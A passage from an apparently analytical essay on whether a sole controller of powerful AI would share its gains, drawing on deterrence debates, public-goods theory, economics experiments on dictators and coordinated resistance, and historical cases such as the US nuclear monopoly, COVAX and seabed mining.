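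Those measures bring back the need to coordinate. States would need to communicate, verify what their rivals were doing, and distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one wouldn't kill civilians. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. A state would therefore have to leave its own projects somewhat exposed. That is a cooperation problem, because each side would rather protect its own projects while still being able to damage its rival's.

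The hardest part of deterring a rival from building superintelligence may be telling how close that rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm might matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the Chinese company had built it with much less infrastructure than American developers used. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for a rival to react. Spying could make the race worse, since a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

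Fairly good intelligence could still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival makes a real bid for dominance. A spy agency detects 90% of real bids but also raises an alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

So about two thirds of alarms would be false. A government that waited for better evidence would start fewer unnecessary fights but be more likely to miss a real bid.

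Another criticism is that sabotage might stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, favors deterrence over a race but warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible. If missile strikes were the only option left, every alarm would force a government to choose between starting a war and possibly letting its rival win. Deterrence also gives most of the world no direct protection, because only a few states could sabotage a major AI project.

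### When spreading power helps

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes one thing people would gain from spreading power, besides protection against one another. A *moral public good* is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. They all benefit from it, no matter who pays. Each person may care too little to pay for it alone, but still be glad to pay if everyone else does.

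Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources. A unit spent on private projects is worth 1 to the person who spends it, and a unit spent on the shared good is worth 0.05 to each person.

With two holders of power, each has 500 units. If they spend everything privately, each gets 500. If they spend everything on the shared good, each gets 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so they won't agree to fund it even if they trust each other completely.

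With 100 holders, each has only 10 units. If they all spend privately, each gets 10, and if they pool everything, each still gets 50. But someone who kept their 10 units while the other 99 contributed would get 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 59.5. Without a way to enforce an agreement to contribute, everyone therefore spends privately and the shared good gets nothing, as it does with two holders.

An agreement among some of them could still help. Any group of more than 20 gains by pooling its resources, so 21 people could agree to contribute only if all 21 did. Each would get 10.5 instead of 10. But the 79 people outside the group would get 20.5 each, so everyone would rather be one of the 79. Forethought found it surprisingly difficult to design a voluntary contract that avoids this problem. With advanced technology, people might even change their own values to stop wanting the shared good, so that they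 could avoid contributing to it.

The result also depends on how much people want for themselves. The table shows how much of the 1,000 units goes to the shared good when private wants are unlimited and when nobody has a private use for more than 50 units.

| | Unlimited wants, no agreement | Unlimited wants, enforced agreement | Limited wants, no agreement | Limited wants, enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
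| **1 holder** | 0 | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| **2 holders** | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| **100 holders** | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If people's wants are limited, a dictator funds the shared good quite generously, and spreading power among 100 people who can't make agreements is the worst option. Forethought accepts that spreading power can backfire in this way. It also notes that people today tend to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, regardless of how much good the money does. If that continued, neither spreading power nor enforcing agreements would change the total given.

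A popular shared good may not be worthwhile. For example, a large majority might agree to fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers, and a nationalist might rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with all of humanity.

Governments have usually paid for public goods through taxes, and Forethought favours combining widely shared power with a government that can tax people to fund what they vote for. This weakens the argument that sole control is needed because people coordinate badly. People who coordinate badly need an authority that can enforce their agreements, but no single party has to decide what those agreements say. But this authority must be stronger than any of the 100 holders. A holder who captured it could collect the other 990 units in taxes and spend all 1,000 privately.

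## Laboratory experiments: whether controllers share and others resist

People with power over other people's money don't always take as much as they can. Economists have tested this by giving volunteers control over small sums of real money. In related experiments, a leader can take money from some participants, and the others decide whether to resist.

### Giving with and without a veto

In the dictator game, one person receives money, such as $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011), a meta-analysis of 616 experimental treatments, found that dictators gave about 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money evenly and 5% gave it all away.

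The ultimatum game adds the rule that the stranger can reject the offer, in which case neither person gets anything. In a 2004 meta-analysis of ultimatum experiments, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found that people offered 40% on average, and that recipients rejected about 16% of offers.

The difference of 12 percentage points is only a rough measure of how much the stranger's veto raises offers, because the two averages come from different sets of experiments. By this measure, people would have given most of what they offered even without the veto, which seems encouraging.

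But the average is a poor guide when there is only one controller. Someone who depends on a single dictator has about a one in three chance of getting nothing, whereas gifts from a hundred dictators would come out close to the average. A veto protects people mainly against the dictators who would give nothing.

The 28% may also overstate how generous people are. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List gave both players $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to divide. When dictators could only give, 71% of them gave something. When they could also take $1 of the other player's money, only 35% gave anything, and when they could take all $5, only 10% did. Each version had just a few dozen dictators, but the drop is very large. Dictators could still give as much as before, so many of the 71% had probably given because keeping everything was the meanest option available,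 and it looked fairly decent once they could also take money.

A controller of a powerful AI could take from others as well as give to them. In another of List's versions of the dictator game, both players had to work for their money, and most dictators then neither gave nor took. This result is mildly reassuring about property people already own, but less so about new wealth, because a controller would probably feel that they had earned whatever their AI produced.

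### Kings and administrators

Dictators in these games divide money from the experimenter. A ruler usually depends on what other people produce, and those people may produce less if they expect to lose it.

In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) tested this with 280 students in 70 groups of four. Each student started with $10. Every $1 a student put into a group fund became $3, which the four shared equally. A contributor got back only 75 cents of each dollar, but each student would earn $30 if all four contributed everything.

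In some groups, one player was a "boss", who moved last but had the same options as everyone else. In others, the last player was a "king", who could also take out what the others had put in. Taking wasn't very profitable. A king who removed $3 from the fund could keep only $1 of it and lost his own 75-cent share, so he gained 25 cents, while the other three lost $2.25 between them.

Groups with a king earned significantly less than groups in which all four players moved at once, partly because the other players contributed less when there was a king (p = 0.01). Bosses added $10.62 to the fund on average, while kings removed $0.63 more than they added. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though, with only 7 bosses and 19 kings.

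Kings behaved much worse in a version with the same possible payoffs but a different starting point. The group began with a common pool of $120. The first three players could each take up to $30, and the king could then take whatever was left. The average king found about $70 in the pool and took about $48.

Cox and colleagues attribute the contrast to reciprocity. A player who puts their own money into the fund has done the king a favour, whereas one who leaves money in a common pool has only refrained from taking it. After noticing the contrast, they doubled the number of groups with kings to check that it wasn't a fluke. Deciding to collect more data after seeing a result makes the significance tests somewhat less reliable, but the contrast is large. If this explanation is right, it is bad news for people living under a controller, who might feel little gratitude to them because wealth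 from an AI would look more like a common pool than like money the public had contributed.

Camera, Charness and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger temptation in *The Dictatorial Public Goods Game*. Each member of a group of four received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The computer then picked one member as administrator, who could either double the contributed points and divide them equally or keep the undoubled points. If everyone contributed everything, the administrator would get 40 points by keeping them and 20 by doubling and sharing them.

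The 180 students formed 15 groups for each of three versions. In the control version, the group always shared the pot. The other two versions had the same payoffs as each other but different wording. One described keeping the pot as the default and sharing it as the active choice, while the other described sharing as the default and keeping the pot as taking it.

| | Always shared | Keeping is the default | Sharing is the default |
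|---|---|---|---|
| **Administrators who kept the pot, single round** | – | 37% | 53% |
| **Administrators who kept the pot, 15 rounds** | – | 26% | 40% |
| **Share of possible gains achieved, single round** | 39% | 31% | 22% |
| **Share of possible gains achieved, 15 rounds** | 43% | 34% | 26% |

Surprisingly, more people took the pot when the instructions called it taking. With 15 groups per version, the effect is fairly uncertain in the single round (p = 0.055) and clearer over 15 rounds (p = 0.023). Under both wordings, participants rated keeping the pot as less socially acceptable than sharing it, so many administrators did something they expected others to disapprove of.

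In the repeated game, members could punish an administrator by contributing less. Under the first wording, they contributed 4.7 points on average after a round in which the administrator shared and 2.9 after one in which the administrator didn't. This may be why administrators kept the pot less often when the game was repeated. But each point was also worth 5 cents in the repeated game, compared with 25 cents in the single round, so they had less to gain by keeping it. The role also rotated, so an administrator would probably be an ordinary member in the next round. A controller of a powerful AI would not expect to need other people's contributions or to give up the role.

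Camera and colleagues suggest letting administrators bind themselves in advance to share the pot once contributions reach a certain level. That would help with the commitment problem as long as someone other than the administrator ran the mechanism.

### Leaders who face elections

The dictators, kings and administrators in these experiments all receive their power by chance. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon let groups choose who would have power. Their first experiment had 216 participants in 24 groups of nine. Each member got 100 tokens per round, and each token contributed to a shared account paid every member 0.15 tokens, or 1.35 across the group.

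In four groups, members decided separately how much to contribute and couldn't talk to one another. Their contributions fell to about 1% after 20 rounds. In another 16 groups, members each round elected an "allocator" who decided how much every member had to contribute. These groups kept average contributions above 85%.

An allocator could do much better personally than 135 tokens, which is what everyone earned when all contributed in full:

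| Who has to contribute | Allocator earns | Others earn | Share of decisions | Allocator wins the next election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | 135 | 135 | 73% | 93% |
| **Everyone except the allocator** | 220 | 120 | 7% | 30% |
| **Four members outside the majority** | 160 | 160 for four allies, 60 for the rest | 3% | 60% |

(Allocators imposed some other pattern in the remaining 17% of decisions.)

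Fear of losing office may not explain why allocators behaved fairly. A former allocator still earned 135 tokens if the next one made everyone contribute, so a purely selfish allocator could take 220, lose the election and be no worse off than if they had been fair from the beginning.

The groups succeeded mainly because they chose their leaders well. Before the first election, members had played five rounds without a leader and could see each candidate's average contribution. Ten of the 16 groups elected their most generous member. When a group elected its least generous member, that person made everyone contribute in full only 17% of the time, compared with about 80% for other allocators. So an elected leader's behaviour depends a lot on whether voters know what the candidates are like.

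Elections also let allocators win by dividing the group. In one group's chat, the allocator proposed that five members pay nothing and four pay everything, and pointed out that the five would win every future vote by five to four. Four others agreed, and the plan lasted several rounds.

In a second experiment, members could refuse to be governed by a leader and set their own contribution, while still benefiting from everyone else's. The six groups that couldn't communicate contributed 11% of their tokens, while the six that could chat beforehand contributed 60%. People were often willing to hand power to a leader, but usually only if they could first discuss it with the other members.

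These allocators could not cancel the next election. They also had a public record from before they gained power, whereas the person who controls an AI may never have had to reveal how they would use it. The experiment therefore supports choosing leaders carefully and keeping the power to replace them, rather than trusting whoever is in charge.

### Bargaining before power shifts

Repeated dealings helped the groups with administrators, at least a little, but they can make outcomes worse when one side is about to become much stronger. Dustin Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), in which participants bargained over how to divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. Raising the chance that the interaction would continue made outcomes more wasteful.

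The ten-year example of A and B shows why. Replace the ten years with rounds worth 100 each, and let *q* be the chance that another round follows. B can fight now and expect 40% of everything, after the damage. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole of the current round, and B can get only 4% of later rounds by force. The current and future rounds are worth 100/(1 − *q*) in total, so B fights if

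40/(1 − *q*) > 100 + 4*q*/(1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is above 62.5%. If the relationship will probably end soon, B can take what A offers today and not worry much about the future. If it will probably last, B has much more to lose by becoming weak.

Tingley's experiment is one of the few direct tests of the claim that rivals may fail to agree because power is shifting. The results support the claim, though the participants were students rather than governments. The results also suggest that telling two AI powers they will have to live together for a long time might not calm them.

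### A game of divide and conquer

The experiments so far are mostly about what the person in charge does. The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui ran a series of experiments on how everyone else responds. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), they used a game based on Weingast's theory of how citizens restrain a ruler.

There is a leader and two other players, A and B. If the leader takes nothing and nobody resists, the leader gets 6 and the others get 8 each. The leader can instead take 6 from A. This destroys 3 of the 6, and the leader keeps 2 and gives 1 to B. A and B then decide separately whether to resist. Resisting costs a player 1 and achieves nothing unless both resist, in which case the leader loses everything.

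The table shows the payoffs to the leader, A and B, in that order, when the leader takes from A and pays B:

| | B accepts | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2, 8 |
| **A resists** | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

A selfish B always accepts, because accepting gets B 9 whatever A does, while resisting gets B 8 if A accepts and 7 if A resists. Since A knows this, A does better by accepting and getting 2 than by resisting alone and getting 1.

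The leader could instead take from both players. If this succeeds, the leader gets 12 and A and B are left with 2 each. But both now have a reason to resist, because they get 7 each if they resist together. If A thinks B will resist with probability *p*, resisting is worth 7*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, which is more than 2 as long as *p* is above one sixth. In the experiment, A and B jointly resisted 69% of these attacks in the first ten rounds. Leaders soon learned to attack only one player, and after the first ten rounds they did so more than 95% of the time when they took anything.

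The theory for selfish players predicts that nobody resists this divide-and-conquer strategy. But B might dislike what the leader is doing enough to make a sacrifice. In a simple version of Cason and Mui's model, B is willing to give up half a unit to reduce the leader's payoff by one unit. B then values accepting at 9 − 4 = 5. Resisting is worth 7 to B if A resists too, and 8 − 4 = 4 if A doesn't. B should therefore resist if the chance that A will resist is more than one third. The game is now a stag hunt, except that A also can't be sure whether B is selfish or willing to make this sacrifice.

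### What repetition and messages changed

The experiment had 522 participants at an Australian and an American university, including 144 from earlier sessions by the same researchers. All participants kept the same role throughout. In half of the treatments, A and B could each send the other one message before deciding, indicating whether they intended to resist. The messages weren't binding, and the leader couldn't see them.

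The results below exclude the first 20 rounds, when participants were still learning:

| | Leader takes, no messages | Leader takes, messages | Both resist, no messages | Both resist, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New partners every round** | 93% | 75% | 7% | 15% |
| **Same partners for 8 rounds** | 80% | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| **Same partners for about 8 rounds, random end** | 88% | 53% | 10% | 27% |
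| **Same partners for 50 rounds** | 67% | 44% | 14% | 22% |

(The last two columns give the share of divide-and-conquer attempts that both players resisted. Each figure comes from 54 or 72 participants.)

Repetition helped less than Weingast's theory might suggest. Without messages, leaders took significantly less only when the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds. Messages reduced taking in every row, although the evidence is weaker for the groups that stayed together for exactly 8 rounds.

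One reason is that repetition helps the leader too. A player who refuses the bribe shows the leader whom to target later. In nine of the games with eight rounds that the leader went on to dominate, B resisted alone in the first round. The leader attacked B next in eight of those nine. To test how much this mattered, Cason and Mui ran other sessions in which they shuffled the A and B labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. Joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%, and the share of beneficiaries who resisted rose from 13% to 30%.

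This is direct evidence that anonymity protects people who resist. Surveillance could remove that protection without stopping people from talking, because leaders who can read the messages use them to choose whom to target.

The most useful messages came from the person whom the leader was bribing:

| Who says they will resist | Number of cases | Both resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 461 | 0% |
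| **Only the victim** | 1,107 | 2% |
| **Only the beneficiary** | 173 | 19% |
| **Both** | 571 | 59% |

(These figures combine the four treatments with messages.)

Victims usually said they would resist, but this had almost no effect unless the beneficiary also said they would resist. Everyone already knew the victim had a reason to resist. The beneficiary's message was informative because a selfish beneficiary had no reason to encourage resistance. So if a controller kept some soldiers and technicians well paid, a public statement from them might do more than another protest by everyone else, provided the controller couldn't punish them for it.

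Even so, participants resisted together in only about three fifths of the cases in which both had said they would. Conversation seems to work better than these simple signals. Cason and Mui (2015) found in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* that successful joint resistance rose from 15% with more restricted communication to 58% when players could write freely to each other. Writing freely mattered more than having several opportunities to exchange messages, perhaps because it lets people appeal to fairness, make promises and explain their reasons.

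Results also varied widely around the averages. Among the sessions that allowed messages and kept players together for 50 rounds, players jointly resisted 89% of divide-and-conquer attempts in one session and none in another, under the same rules. When success depends on what people expect of each other, two similar populations can end up in very different situations. Even with excellent experimental data, it would therefore be hard to predict how a particular country would respond to a controller.

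### How much resistance would deter a leader

A selfish leader doesn't need to be certain of success. Taking from A is worth 8 if it works and 0 if both players resist, while taking nothing is worth 6. If *r* is the chance of joint resistance, taking is worthwhile when

8(1 − *r*) > 6

or whenever *r* is below 25%. With no messages and new partners every round, *r* was about 7%, so taking was worth 7.4 on average. Simple messages raised *r* to 15%, which still left taking worth 6.8. If *r* were 58%, as it was with free discussion, taking would be worth only 3.4. Better communication can therefore change a leader's decision even if resistance often fails.

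The result could change if the prize were larger. By the same calculation, if a successful seizure were worth 60 instead of 8, resistance would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter the leader. A controller who could gain permanent dominance might accept a very high risk of being overthrown, particularly if the alternative was to give up the AI and face prosecution. The leader could also offer larger bribes. In the experiment, B gives up 2 units to defeat the leader. If the leader offered B 50, far fewer people would probably refuse.

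### From the laboratory to a powerful AI

The most serious limitation of these experiments is that their rules determine what resistance can achieve. In Cason and Mui's game, the leader always falls if both players resist. The experiment therefore tests whether people act together when doing so would work, but not whether it would work against a controller with automated factories and an army of robots.

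Resistance in the game is also unusually safe and easy to organise. Only two people have to agree, and resisting costs them one unit, worth a few cents. A real uprising might need thousands of people, some of whom could go to prison or die. These differences suggest the experiments overstate how often people would resist. But people outside the lab have friends, unions, churches and a shared history, and they may care far more about their freedom than students care about a few experimental points. It isn't obvious which differences matter more.

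The evidence on sharing has a similar problem. The administrators who kept the pot in a single round gained only around $2, and people could be more selfish when they have much more to gain. But a very rich controller could also share income much more cheaply than a laboratory dictator with $10 can, so we can't tell from the experiments whether people would get a comfortable income. They are even weaker evidence on whether a controller would share decisions, because a laboratory dictator can give money away without giving up any power.

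Students may not be typical either. In Engel's meta-analysis, older people gave more than students did, so the general public may be somewhat more generous than these results suggest. But a controller who has won a race for a powerful AI, or taken it from its owners, is probably more ambitious and less troubled by other people's objections than the average volunteer. The least generous allocators could be a better guide to how such a person would behave than the average of all participants.

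Companies and governments also make decisions in groups. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, repeated the resistance game with a small group in place of each player. Groups in the leader's role took from others as often as individual leaders did, and the other groups resisted as often as individuals did. So deciding as a group doesn't by itself seem to make people more restrained. But unlike these volunteers, an organisation's members can refuse to carry out its decisions, and the person at the top may be able to dismiss anyone who objects.

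None of these experiments lets the leader reduce the need for other people, which is what automation might do. Cason and Mui planned a version in which the leader could pay for a chance to read the other players' messages, and the others could try to resist that as well. A further experiment could let the leader pay to make resistance less effective, starting while A and B could still stop it. This would show whether people resist a gradual loss of leverage before they lose any money, or wait until the leader starts taking from them and resistance no longer works.

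## History: states that held a decisive technology or a scarce good

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, which is probably the closest any state has come to the position of an actor that alone controls a powerful AI. It offered to put the technology under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The United States never used its monopoly to dominate the world, even though no other state could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

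### An offer to give up the bomb

In January 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to work out how countries could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the committee's consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

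The consultants didn't think inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, because a country could do much of the work towards a bomb while honestly preparing to generate electricity. They wanted an international authority to own the dangerous parts of the industry itself. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, control would depend less on inspections than on this ownership of facilities, materials and processes. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would notice, and other countries would have plants of their own to fall back on. (Proposals for a joint AI project that divide its data centres between members rely on similar reasoning.)

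President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it before presenting it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, his two main additions were penalties for violations and a rule that no country could use its veto to escape them. The original report had deliberately avoided both subjects. Under Baruch's version, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

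The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries abolishing nuclear weapons before they set up the authority, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* explains that the Soviet Union refused the plan because, in the meantime, it would have stopped the Soviet programme while leaving the United States with a decisive nuclear superiority.

This looks like a commitment problem. Suppose the Soviet Union assigned a value of 7 to a working system of international control, 5 to both countries having the bomb, and 0 to only the United States having it. It would accept the plan only if it thought the United States was at least 71% likely to disarm later. Even after disarming, the United States would still have had scientists who knew how to build a bomb if the system collapsed, while Soviet scientists would have lost years of practice. Baruch's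 penalties offered little reassurance, because the United States and its friends had a comfortable majority at the United Nations.

Soviet leaders also didn't have to trust anyone, because their country was secretly building its own bomb during the negotiations, with help from spies at Los Alamos, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway doubts that Stalin would have gone without one even if the Americans had been more open with him from the start. If Holloway is right, better drafting wouldn't have saved the plan.

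The two sides may have been closer on inspections than this suggests. A scientific adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union proposed something very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1947. Other countries rejected it. The two superpowers agreed on that treaty in 1968, but by then both had large arsenals and neither had to disarm first. The treaty limited how many other countries got the bomb but did not establish shared control of it.

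### A broken promise to an ally

Britain's experience is a closer parallel to prize-sharing, because Britain had helped to develop the atomic bomb. British scientists did much of the early research, and several of the best went to Los Alamos. At Quebec in 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their work and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In a secret note the next year, they agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

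In August 1946 the McMahon Act ended this collaboration by banning the transfer of nuclear secrets to any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress didn't know about the wartime agreements. Roosevelt had died, and his promise didn't bind Congress. So a state that holds a decisive technology can break a sharing deal made in good faith, because the people who made the promise no longer decide whether to keep it.

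Britain had no way to enforce the deal. It decided in 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and again had something to offer.

An ally cut off from a powerful AI might not have six years to catch up. It would be in a better position if it already held a usable copy of the model, because it could keep using that copy after a new law barred further sharing.

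### Why the United States did not dominate the world

Some people thought the United States should use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. But the bomb didn't even prevent Soviet gains in Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union began its blockade of West Berlin that June.

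The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender or its army to stop advancing. The United States had also cut its forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million, so it had no means of governing the Soviet Union even if an attack destroyed much of the country.

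A surprise attack on the Soviet Union also raised moral and political objections. NSC-68, a major review of American strategy in 1950, rejected one partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it probably wouldn't work. Officials had also thought they had more time. In mid-1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

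Most historians combine these explanations and give military weakness a prominent place. They disagree more about how much moral restraint added. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), perhaps the best-known case for moral restraint, describes a taboo that developed gradually after 1945, so the taboo should explain less about the years of monopoly than about later decades. Holloway emphasises that Stalin took care not to appear intimidated, which made the bomb less useful for threats.

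The case is therefore only weak evidence that a controller would hold back, because American leaders never had to choose between restraint and an easy victory. We would know much more about how far their principles restrained them if they had expected to win quickly and easily.

AI could remove some of the limits these states faced. A nuclear bomb can destroy a city but can't police it, whereas AI might eventually do the work of soldiers, officials and informers. An automated economy could also produce weapons much faster than the United States produced nuclear bombs in 1947.

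An AI monopoly could be harder to detect than the American nuclear monopoly, but it could also end more suddenly. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days of the first Soviet test, while an AI developer can train and use a new system without leaving any comparable trace. That would help a controller increase its lead unnoticed. Soviet spies could steal a bomb design but not the uranium, reactors and factories needed to build it, whereas a thief who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

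### Whether other states join forces

If a controller tried to dominate the world, other states might unite against it. According to a popular theory in international relations, states tend to do this, and the result is usually a *balance of power*. Its supporters can point to the European coalitions that defeated Napoleon and Hitler. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) asked whether the theory also holds outside modern Europe.

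They used eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth also published the studies as a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). The cases include Assyria, the Greek cities' resistance to Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the warring states of ancient China, the Americas around the time of the Aztecs and Incas, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

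In most of these places, one power dominated its neighbours for a long time. The Greek defeat of the Persian invasion is the clearest success for balancing, and even then many Greek cities stayed neutral or sided with Persia. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that their evidence contradicts any theory in which international systems tend towards balance. Eight cases are too few for a reliable success rate, particularly as the researchers left out modern Europe, where the evidence for the theory is strongest. But a reviewer of four volumes on the subject, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, also thought the evidence ruled out the stronger versions of the theory.

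Balancing often failed for reasons familiar from the theory of cooperation. Each state wanted others to do the fighting. States were often unsure which neighbour was the greatest threat until it was too late. They could have copied the reforms that had made the rising power strong, but those reforms often threatened their own elites.

The state of Qin's conquest of China shows how a rising power can also exploit these problems, by dividing rival states as a ruler might divide groups of citizens. For much of the period, its six main rivals were together stronger than Qin. Qin made separate deals with some of them and bribed their ministers to break up alliances. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered all six, one after another, ending with Qi, which had stood aside while the others fell.

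These cases are fairly discouraging about whether everyone else could constrain a controller. Conquerors were often limited by the difficulty of governing distant territory and by new powers growing up outside the system they dominated, rather than by a coalition. Neither limit would necessarily restrain the controller of a powerful AI, because the AI might be able to administer an empire and no unknown states remain.

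A rising AI power might also give its rivals much less warning. Qin's rise took more than a century, and its neighbours could see its armies. States today may disagree about whether a rival's AI is dangerous, and an alliance could become useless while they were still discussing it. But a state that fell behind might catch up without allies, because copying a stolen model is much easier than copying Qin's army and tax system would have been.

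### Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines are useful evidence because many governments said in advance that they wanted to share this scarce and valuable technology, and we can count what they shared. Although the vaccines gave nobody the power to dominate the world, the case bears mostly on whether parties can agree beforehand to share, and partly on whether a supplier keeps its promise once its own people need the good.

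COVAX, an international scheme set up in 2020, was supposed to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together. According to Gavi, an alliance that helped run it, COVAX's original targets for the end of 2021 were about 950 million free doses for lower-income countries, up to 950 million for countries that could pay, and 100 million for people such as refugees, or 2 billion in total.

Rich countries had a good reason to join a shared vaccine pool, because nobody knew which vaccines would work. Suppose each candidate had an independent 50% chance. A country that ordered only one would have a 50% chance of getting a working vaccine, while a country that shared in a pool of six would have a 98% chance. But rich countries could afford to order all six themselves. By the end of August 2020, before any of the vaccines had completed their trials, the United States had ordered at least 800 million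 doses from six developers for a population of about 330 million. By early 2021 the United Kingdom had ordered 357 million doses of seven vaccines, more than five for each resident.

The World Health Organization said that a lack of cash had limited COVAX's ability to sign early contracts, according to Down To Earth's *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year end*. Rich countries therefore placed binding orders with manufacturers before COVAX could place many of its own.

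Contracts didn't always help either. The Indian government banned COVAX's key supplier, the Serum Institute of India, from exporting vaccines. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine* describes the ban as the most serious of the supply problems that led COVAX to cut its 2021 target from 2 billion doses to 930 million. The ban is easy to understand, since India was facing a terrible wave of infections, but a promise to share matters most when the country holding the supply also needs it.

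By 30 December 2021, COVAX had delivered about 910 million doses, according to provisional UNICEF figures in Press Herald's *Covax facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). That was 46% of the original target, and about a third of the doses arrived in December. Gavi (2023) put the total at nearly 2 billion doses for 146 economies when COVAX closed at the end of 2023, so COVAX roughly reached its original target two years late.

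Gavi estimates that those doses still prevented 2.7 million deaths in lower-income economies. By the end, 57% of people there had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. Countries shared much more once they had more vaccine than they needed, which fits the argument that sharing takes little sacrifice when a good is abundant. It doesn't suggest that countries will share a good while it is scarce, which is when the vaccine doses were most valuable.

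Access to an AI could be easier to share than early vaccines were. Each vaccine dose can go to only one person, while a developer can copy its model at almost no cost and is limited mainly by its chips. However, the owner of an AI can cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can take back a vaccination. A delay could also matter more. Countries that received vaccines two years late lost lives, but a country that gets AI late could also lose the ability to defend itself.

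### A rule written before the wealth existed

The deep seabed is a better test of agreements made in advance than COVAX, which governments improvised during an emergency. Governments began writing a sharing rule for the seabed long before anyone could mine it commercially.

Parts of the ocean floor are covered in nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the seabed outside national jurisdiction the "common heritage" of humankind. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains that no state may claim any of this seabed and that countries must share the economic benefits of mining fairly. The International Seabed Authority regulates the mining. The convention also provides for the Enterprise, a body that would mine on behalf of the international community.

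The parties weren't equally uncertain about who would benefit, though. Industrial countries expected their own companies to mine the seabed first, and they objected to several of the rules, including one that required mining companies to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms. In 1994, countries revised the regime to meet these objections. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI of the Convention* states that the technology rule "shall not apply". It also ended limits on production and member states' duty to finance the Enterprise.

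Poorer countries therefore gave up part of the deal before there was anything to share, mainly to persuade richer ones to join. Many did, but the United States still hasn't, partly because of its concerns about the seabed mining rules, as Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA finalizes changes to deep seabed mining regulations* notes.

For thirty years this made little difference, because nobody was mining. Then the prospect of wealth from mining came closer. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources*, which presents seabed minerals as a matter of national security. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Seabed Authority, soon applied through an American subsidiary for permission to mine under a 1980 US law.

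Other companies followed. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, examines the main area of interest, in the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii. The Seabed Authority's exploration contracts there cover 1.23 million square kilometres, and companies have applied for, or already hold, American rights to an area about half that size. Some of these claims overlap with areas the Authority has reserved for future mining and to benefit developing countries.

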